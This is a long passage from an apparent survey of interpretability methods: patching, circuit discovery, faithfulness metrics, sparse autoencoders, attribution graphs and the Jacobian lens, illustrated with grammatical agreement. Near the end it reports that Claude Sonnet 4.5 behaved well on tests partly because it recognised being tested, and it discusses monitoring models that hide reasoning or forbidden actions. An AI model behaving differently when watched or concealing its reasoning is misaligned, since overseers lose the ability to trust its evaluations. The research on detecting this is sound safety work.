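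Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also show that the percentage measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. Lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference for it without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that consistently halves the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this may produce a direction that only returns one particular answer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

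The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names and got nearly the same results, with accuracies of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP layer. They disagree mainly about whether an intervention should show what a network can do or what it does on ordinary inputs. For ordinary inputs, Makelov and colleagues have the better case. Patching the MLP layer's whole activation transfers everything that normally differs there between the two sentences, but it doesn't move the answer towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two signals that cancel out, but they think it implausible that nearly every such layer would.

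However, comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation isn't enough to identify a genuine direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues trusted that direction because it fitted what they knew about the surrounding components. The heads that pass on the repeated name's position write to it, and it lies close to the direction that most affects where the name-mover heads attend.

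## Circuit analysis: tracing how components pass information

Makelov and colleagues judged their two directions using a circuit, which is a map of how GPT-2 small handles the two-name sentences. Activation patching can show that a component affects the output, while a circuit also specifies where that component gets its input, which later components use its result, and in what order.

Suppose patching either an attention head or a later MLP layer changes the verb from "is" to "are". The head may be sending the MLP layer information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Or the MLP layer may be getting that information from another head, while the first head affects the output directly. Patching the two components separately can't distinguish these cases.

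### Nodes, edges and paths

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later one, because a node's input is the sum of all earlier outputs in the residual stream. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output scores. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

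Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. For the head and the MLP layer above, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on the "authors" sentence and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the "author" sentence, but give the MLP layer the stored output. Every other component still receives the head's ordinary output.
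3. Let the MLP layer and everything after it recompute, then measure the logit difference.

If the verb shifts towards "are", the MLP layer reads the head's signal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching as the last step of an investigation, to find out whether one component affects another directly or through a third. The answer depends on which components count as separate nodes. Wang and colleagues treated MLP layers as part of the direct path between heads, so their version would not have separated this head from this MLP layer. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour takes place. But path patching alone only identifies important heads, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out in a comparison of circuits across languages, so finding out what those heads do takes other evidence.

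Direct logit attribution measures what a component contributes to the scores without passing through any later component. The final residual stream is a sum of all the components' outputs, so apart from a final rescaling, the logit difference is also a sum:

direct contribution of c = (output of c) · (u_are − u_is)

Here u_are and u_is are the vectors that the model's last matrix uses to score the two words. The calculation needs only an ordinary run of the model, and combining it with patching can reveal intermediate steps. For example, if patching a head raises the logit difference by 2, but the head's direct contribution rises by only 0.3, most of the head's effect passes through later components.

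### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes the two-name sentences from the section on activation patching. Working back from the output, they found 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary". At the time, they knew of no more detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model. The task is still used as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

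They also proposed tests for circuits in general. The first is faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Hanna and colleagues calculate it in the same way as the recovery from a patch:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's score on clean inputs, b′ is its score on corrupted inputs, and m is the circuit's score on clean inputs. If the full model's logit difference is +3 on clean inputs and −2 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches +2.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/5 = 0.9. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 2.5/3 = 0.83. By their measure, the circuit for names scored 87 percent.

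A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two parallel pathways and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them passes the test. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to stay alike after losing the same components. In symbols, with F for average performance, C for the circuit and M for the model,

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. If K is the one pathway that the researchers found, the circuit has nothing left but the model still works, so the difference is large.

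Wang and colleagues couldn't test every set of heads. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. A third test, minimality, requires every component to matter in at least one setting, and all 26 heads passed.

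If the model works by detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, mentioning both names twice should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. With an added sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

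### The agreement circuit in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà combine most of these methods. They used CausalGym sentences in which a relative clause, such as one starting with "that embarrassed", separates "executive" or "executives" from the verb. They first patched the residual stream. In early layers, this changed the verb only when they patched the subject noun, but around layer 13 the important position shifted to the last one. They then patched the outputs of whole layers, which showed that attention in layer 13 moved information about the subject to the last position and that later MLP layers, especially MLP 13, used it.

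They then patched individual heads at the last position. L13H7 (head 7 in layer 13) had the largest effect, followed by L17H4. A third head, L17H7, worked against the correct verb. L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun, but L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, so its role would be hard to guess from an attention plot. L13H7 may not need to focus on the subject noun because "that" and the verb after it have already received information about the subject by the middle layers.

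To find out what L13H7 writes, Ferrando and Costa-jussà collected its outputs and computed their first principal component, the direction along which the outputs vary most. The values along this direction clearly separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones.

To find what reads this signal, they used direct logit attribution. Most of the direct contribution to the verb came from MLP layers 13 to 16. MLP 13 contributed most, and a single neuron, number 2069, dominated its contribution. This is the neuron from the first section that favours "are" when its value is positive and "is" when it is negative. Neurons in Gemma can take either sign because each multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

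neuron value = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

The dot product of L13H7's output and the neuron's w_in was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, the signs required for the neuron to favour the right verb. This is good evidence that the neuron reads the head's signal, but it comes from ordinary runs and covers only one of the two factors. A path patch from the head to the neuron would test the connection more directly.

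The last step was an intervention on the direction itself:

new head output = old head output ± α · (first principal component from English)

They chose the intervention strength α on separate validation data. The intervention reversed the grammatical number of the Spanish verbs. In one example, the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" ("was" or "is") dropped out of the ten most likely tokens, and the plural forms "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") entered.

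The Spanish circuit used the same three heads as the English one, but MLP 17 contributed notably more. One neuron in MLP 17 activates only for plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. So the two languages share a signal for number, but some of the neurons that respond to it are more specialised.

### A probe's work without a classifier

Patching L13H7 showed that its output matters, but not what information it contains. Researchers would normally train a probe to find that information, but here the principal component gave a direction along which singular and plural differ. Computing it requires no labels, so the direction can't be the result of a flexible classifier fitting arbitrary labels. The researchers needed labels only afterwards, to see that the two groups of points were singular and plural sentences.

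This shortcut worked because patching had already narrowed the search to one head whose output varied mainly with number. In CausalGym, principal component analysis of the residual stream gave directions with about half the causal effect of those from a linear probe, perhaps because so much else varies there. If L13H7's output had varied more with the topic of the sentence than with number, the first component would probably have missed number, though a probe could still have found it. As with a probe, the separation is evidence only that the head's output encodes number, and the evidence that the model uses this information came from the steering experiment.

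Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in two other Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, L19H3 matters most, and its first principal component again separates singular from plural. Steering with the English direction greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb, but fully reversed it only for plural subjects. In Gemma 7B, the corresponding head is L22H6, but they report only patching and principal component results for it, not steering. The causal evidence for a shared direction is therefore strongest in Gemma 2B, the smallest and most closely studied model. They also report no faithfulness score, so the study doesn't establish how much of the model's agreement behaviour these components explain.

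### Agreement in GPT-2 and in 29 languages

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for an agreement circuit in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Alice" (walks) and "Alice and Bob" (walk). Africa patched each head in turn, ranked the heads by their effect, and added them to the circuit one at a time if they improved its accuracy. To test a circuit, Africa ablated all the other heads with activations from other prompts. The circuit for the basic task then became the starting point for harder ones:

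| Setting | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Pronoun | 22 | 57% | 88% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Past tense | 55 | 63% | 86% |
| Introductory word | 82 | 78% | 91% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| Everything combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The compact 12-head circuit is nearly as accurate as the model, but the model is right only 70 percent of the time, and guessing between two forms would give 50 percent. Every subject in that setting is singular, so a circuit that always selected "walks" would score perfectly without representing number. With plural subjects, even the 23-head circuit was close to chance. Africa suspects that the greedy search caused the low scores, since it can miss heads that help only in combination, and warns against reading much into them.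 The circuit for everything combined uses 125 of the model's 144 heads, so it does little to narrow down the mechanism.

The most influential head was in the last layer, which fits the Gemma result that late heads mattered most. The comparison is limited because Africa neither searched nor ablated the MLP layers, and so could not have found a counterpart to neuron 2069 with this method.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026) sacrifices detail for breadth, covering 29 languages and six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The prompts resemble grammar-book entries ("Conjugation of the verb … in present tense: he"). The researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, such as Spanish "met-o" and "met-es". They patched each head separately between prompts with different pronouns to map the heads' effects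 for each language. They then correlated these maps across languages within each model.

Their main measure was recovery of the difference between the two verb forms. Among the 24 languages that the study classes as having overt agreement, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 across the types of contrast. A second measure, the rise in the correct form's logit, also works for languages such as Chinese and Swedish, where the verb doesn't change. By this measure, languages with agreement resembled each other much more than they resembled languages without it.

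English falls in between because its regular present-tense verbs change only for "he", "she" or "it". In all six models, English resembled the languages with agreement more closely in those cases. This helps explain the strong overlap between English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà used pairs like "has" and "have", where English marks agreement.

The two studies agree that a limited set of heads helps carry agreement information and that languages share some of them. But the correlations use absolute values, so a head that supports the correct verb in one language and opposes it in another still counts as a match. The researchers also compared how shared heads divide their attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found an average similarity of 0.93. High values are easy to get on this measure because there are only three shares and most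 of the attention goes to "everything else". Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which the researchers contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. They also didn't test whether a head encodes number along the same direction in each language, or which neurons read it, so those parts of the Gemma result remain untested outside the Gemma family.

### Automated circuit discovery

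Tracing a circuit by hand takes many patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this stage with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Choose clean and corrupted prompts, a threshold τ, and the components that count as nodes. Start with every edge in the circuit.
2. Begin at the output and take the edges into that node one at a time.
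3. Replace the signal along an edge with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how far the output probabilities move from the full model's.
4. If this distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows by less than τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next node back, and continue to the input.

ACDC keeps earlier deletions in place while it tests the next edge. It can therefore detect an edge that matters only once its backup is gone, but its result can also depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues saw this dependence in one of their experiments. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, and its success varied with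 the metric and threshold.

Conmy and colleagues also adapted Subnetwork Probing, an older method that removes as much of a network as possible while a linear probe can still recover linguistic information from it. They dropped the probe and instead required the remaining network to match the full model's output, so the method searches for the parts that produce a behaviour rather than the parts that preserve an encoding.

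ACDC needs a run for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues describe its cost as exponential in the number of nodes, but each edge comes up only once, so the cost grows roughly with the square of that number. Their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies the gradient approximation from the section on activation patching to edges:

score of edge u → v = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

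L is the loss, such as the negative logit difference. All edges into the same input share one gradient, so a single backward pass is enough to score the whole graph. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Although the scores often differed from the results of real patches, EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average across three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the task where they tried it.

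Hanna and colleagues developed EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") to address EAP's trouble with flat gradients. It blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients over the blends. The attention example from the patching section shows why this helps. A patch moved a score from +6 to −6, which lowered the attention weight by almost 1, but the gradient at +6 gave a predicted fall of only 0.03. If the score moves in a straight line between the two inputs, averaging the gradients at +6, +3.6, +1.2, −1.2 and −3.6 gives a predicted fall of 0.98.

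| Method | Computation for each pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small |
| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG with five steps | about five times as much as EAP |

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on many tasks, while circuits from real patching were sometimes even more faithful. Although their faithfulness differed, the circuits from both gradient methods shared most of their nodes with known circuits, so overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studies why models overstate their confidence, using EAP-IG as a compromise between compute-heavy patching and unreliable gradients.

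Averaging over blends also lets EAP-IG use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though its gradient is zero on the clean input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as an advantage because researchers often use the same divergence to evaluate circuits. However, a good score then partly reflects how the method selected the edges, so a second metric is worth reporting.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

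Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested how far a faithfulness score depends on the details of the ablation. They started with the circuit for two-name sentences and its score of 87 percent, then varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | lower |
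| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Compute the average activation from more prompts | higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of the logit differences | higher |

The median score was well over 100 percent with edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this ablation method best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing on many prompts.

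Faithfulness scores above 100 percent often mean that the circuit leaves out components that suppress the behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies circuits made of learned features instead of heads. It reports a faithfulness of 3.48 (348 percent) for one type of sentence that readers easily misinterpret at first. The researchers suspect that this circuit lacks many features with negative effects. Another of their circuits scored only 0.07, probably because it needs many more features.

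Some of the variation arises because different ablations remove different information, which changes the task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Replacing all of the model's activations with average activations gives about 33 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0 percent, because those activations supply a wrong answer.

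Miller and colleagues demonstrated the same point on a tiny transformer that they could check exactly, because it was compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so under that method the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing the edge's signal with one from another prompt preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so under this method the edge can be left out. Earlier tests had marked three discovery algorithms wrong for omitting such edges. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when the researchers used the same type of ablation to define it and to search for it.

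Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to match the claim. A circuit that consists of edges needs edge ablation, and one that specifies token positions needs ablation at those positions. For the two-name sentences, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism for producing a name at all, while replacing activations with their average over similar sentences suits one who only wants to know how the model selects the right name. They also ask researchers to describe the procedure exactly and to report worst-case as well as average results.

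Hanna and colleagues had expected ablating with averages and ablating with activations from other prompts to give similar results. For the two-name circuit, the difference was statistically significant with node ablation but not with edge ablation, which they use. But for a circuit that completes Python documentation, the choice made a large difference with edge ablation too. So researchers can't assume the two are interchangeable, and comparing the faithfulness of circuits from different papers makes little sense unless the ablations match.

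## Sparse features and attribution graphs compared with probes

Circuits made of heads and neurons are easiest to interpret when each part has a single job. Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B is close to this, since its value depends largely on whether the subject is plural. Many neurons seem less specialized. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If patching showed that such a neuron affects a verb, a researcher still wouldn't know what information it had supplied.

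The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept has a direction that involves many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Some researchers therefore stopped using neurons as their units of analysis and tried to recover the directions, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

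A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W x + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that feature is active. W, c, b and the directions are all learned, and there are usually many more features than coordinates in x. In the original form of the method, training minimises this loss over millions of activations:

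loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Afterwards, a researcher reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "plural noun".

The penalty on activity also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature values. If a single feature should have the value 4 and λ is 1, the loss (4 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 3.5. Brinkmann and colleagues used a gated sparse autoencoder, which reduces this bias by choosing the active features separately from estimating their strength.

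Some reconstruction error always remains, so an analysis of the features alone misses whatever the error contains. The error can also make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

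A probe for grammatical number is trained on sentences labelled singular or plural and returns one direction, while a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and returns thousands, some of which may represent properties nobody thought to label. This answers Belinkov's objection that probes find only what researchers look for. But there is no guarantee that any feature will correspond to number, because the loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and a property that accounts for little of the activation might get no feature of its own or be divided among several. Like linear probes, sparse autoencoders can miss nonlinear encodings, and finding a feature is no evidence that the model uses it.

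### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features shared across languages in Llama 3 and Aya 23, two decoder models with 8 billion parameters each. Over 90 percent of Llama 3's training text is English, while Aya 23 was designed for 23 languages. The researchers trained an autoencoder for each model on residual-stream activations from layer 16, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

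They then used probes to find the features for number, gender, tense and other concepts. For each concept and language, they summed the activations over the tokens of each grammatically annotated sentence and trained a linear classifier on the sums. They used a form of attribution patching based on integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affected the classifier's score, and kept the top 32 features for each classifier.

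The overlap between languages reached 50 percent for some concepts. Overlap here is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of 32 with a 50 percent overlap share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

To see how much the shared features mattered, the researchers ablated every feature influential in at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' performance fell to 61 percent on average, which they describe as close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent.

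These results show that probes for different languages use many of the same features. Brinkmann and colleagues also take them as evidence that models rely on shared representations, but the attribution and ablation measured effects only on the probes, not on next-token predictions, so they don't show that the model itself uses those features.

A second experiment tested the model's own output. Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers set one feature per concept to a multiple of its highest observed value. They picked these features by hand from the multilingual set, changed them at the last token of each generation step, and left the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. To score a translation, they ran it through the unmodified model and checked whether the probe's label had changed, for example from present to past. Changing one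 feature was often enough to change the label, although for some concepts it often failed. It rarely affected the other concepts they tested.

So this study relies on probes when selecting and ablating features and when scoring the translations. The researchers also report anecdotally that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on generation, an example of the gap between encoding and use. Steering typically required values outside the normal range, and extreme values could make the model repeat one token indefinitely.

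A single feature can also represent grammatical properties that are marked together in one word. The sets of multilingual features for two different grammatical values overlapped by 13.9 percent on average, but those for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6 percent, plausibly because a French pronoun such as "il" marks both.

### Feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) combined sparse autoencoders with the circuit methods of the previous section. The researchers trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention and MLP layers and on the residual stream. They made each feature and each reconstruction error a node in the graph, so that features and errors together reproduce the original activations exactly. They then used integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the logit difference, and kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded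 a threshold.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, including sentences with a relative clause or a prepositional phrase before the verb. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Unlike a list of heads, the resulting circuits can be interpreted directly, because they contain features for the subject's number and others that promote matching verb forms.

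Marks and colleagues also used features to repair a classifier. They trained it on short biographies in which profession and gender always went together, so it learned to rely on gender. They inspected the features that influenced it and ablated those that seemed to be about gender. This removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender without any training data that separated the two properties.

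### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a larger version of this approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial decoder model. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder reads the residual stream at each layer and learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs. Each feature can contribute to the predicted outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

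An analysis of a prompt has five steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this replacement model had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, keep its attention weights fixed, and add the transcoder's errors back in. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output scores.
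4. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. Test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions, so the weight of a connection is simple to calculate:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (effect of one unit of s on the input to t)

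The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas lay between features for Dallas and features that promoted the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A probe for "Texas" might also have detected the intermediate step, but the graph provided a hypothesis about where that information came from and what it affected.

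The intervention in the last step is essential because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original without the added errors and fixed attention. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement's top token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the original model. Since the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to "Dallas", although where heads attend is often a central part of a mechanism.

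Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are mostly successes, and even these leave out much of the computation. The method is useful for generating hypotheses, but it may not produce one for a given prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If learned features match a model's own concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need little training data and work well on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers tested this in early 2025, with mostly disappointing results.

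Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 binary classification datasets. They trained probes on autoencoder features, mainly from Gemma 2 9B, and compared them with logistic regression and other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. They included conditions in which features should have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For each dataset, they chose the classifier with the best validation score, first from the standard methods alone and then from the standard methods and feature-based probes together. Including the feature-based probes did not consistently improve results, although they outperformed the standard methods on some datasets.

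Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The task was to detect harmful requests, including attempts to evade the model's safeguards that looked unlike the training examples. Linear probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together worked well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also generalised worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had probably lost some relevant information.

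*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For steering, another language model rated whether each text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2, and a text that fails completely on any of them gets 0.

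| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but the worst at steering, another case in which a direction that predicts a property well is poor for changing it. Autoencoder features steered slightly better than the probe, but much worse than asking the model in the prompt. The last two rows also show that much of the features' weakness at detection came from choosing them by automatically written descriptions. When labelled examples guided the choice, the features detected nearly as well as the probe, but the same examples could be used to train a probe.

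In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defended the method. They argue that the negative results come from tasks where somebody has already named the concept, and that features should be more valuable when researchers don't know what to look for, such as which properties of a headline attract readers. This seems right and fits the biography experiment, where the features let researchers see that the classifier relied on gender. However, the claim is narrower than the original hope. Even for discovery, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose mislabelled data and misleading correlations in their datasets about as well as features could.

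Researchers still work on sparse autoencoders. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them a valuable tool and introduced a new version developed in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

### From full explanations to practical monitoring

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They regretted judging autoencoders by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. They had learned far more from concrete tasks with measurable results. For example, they had predicted that sparse classifiers would be more robust on unfamiliar data, but found that this was mostly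 false.

The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to complex ones only when those fail. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 percent, partly because the model recognised it was being tested. Without mapping the circuit, researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 percent.

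Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research.

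Lindsey argues for reading activations directly because a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their computation without putting it into words, someone who reads only the text will miss more of it. After an incident, such as a cyberattack on real systems or an attempt to hide a forbidden action, investigators also need to find out what the model was "thinking".

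For these reasons, a quick reading of activations is useful, and a probe provides one. That may be enough for monitoring, but finding the cause of a behaviour still requires an intervention.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe for unspoken thoughts needs labelled examples of them, which are hard to collect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic paper, introduced the Jacobian lens, which avoids this problem by using the model's vocabulary as the list of possible concepts. For each activation, the lens estimates which words that activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

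A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final residual stream at position t′. The researchers averaged this matrix over source positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ h))

W is the matrix that the model uses to score words, and "norm" is its usual final rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words for any activation. The older logit lens, a form of vocabulary projection, applies W directly to the middle layer. It therefore assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, while Jₗ corrects for differences between them.

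Apart from the rescaling, a word's score is the dot product of the activation with one row of the matrix W Jₗ. The lens is therefore a set of linear readouts, one for each word in the vocabulary. Their directions come from the average effect of activations on the model's output instead of from labelled examples.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", and it output only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens ranked words related to introspection highly, along with words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. The list switched to the predicted next token only in the last few layers.

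Averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the activation's effect in one particular context, but it can also hide real effects. If a direction raises the score of "are" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens shows nothing, even though the direction changes the score in every context. The average also only estimates the effect of small changes, so an intervention is still needed to show that a model uses what the lens displays on a given prompt. The researchers ran such interventions, for example by swapping an activation's values along two of the lens's directions. When they suppressed the lens's directions more broadly, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

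The lens can only display concepts that correspond to a single token, although the paper explores extensions to phrases. Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the model. To reduce the noise, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) grouped activations into clusters, computed a separate Jacobian for each, and learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. Their J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

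For the sentence about the author and the senators, a probe is probably still the better tool. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the representations the lens picks out are not involved in using correct grammar, recalling simple facts or speaking fluently. So if the lens shows no word related to "plural", that is little evidence that the subject's number is missing.

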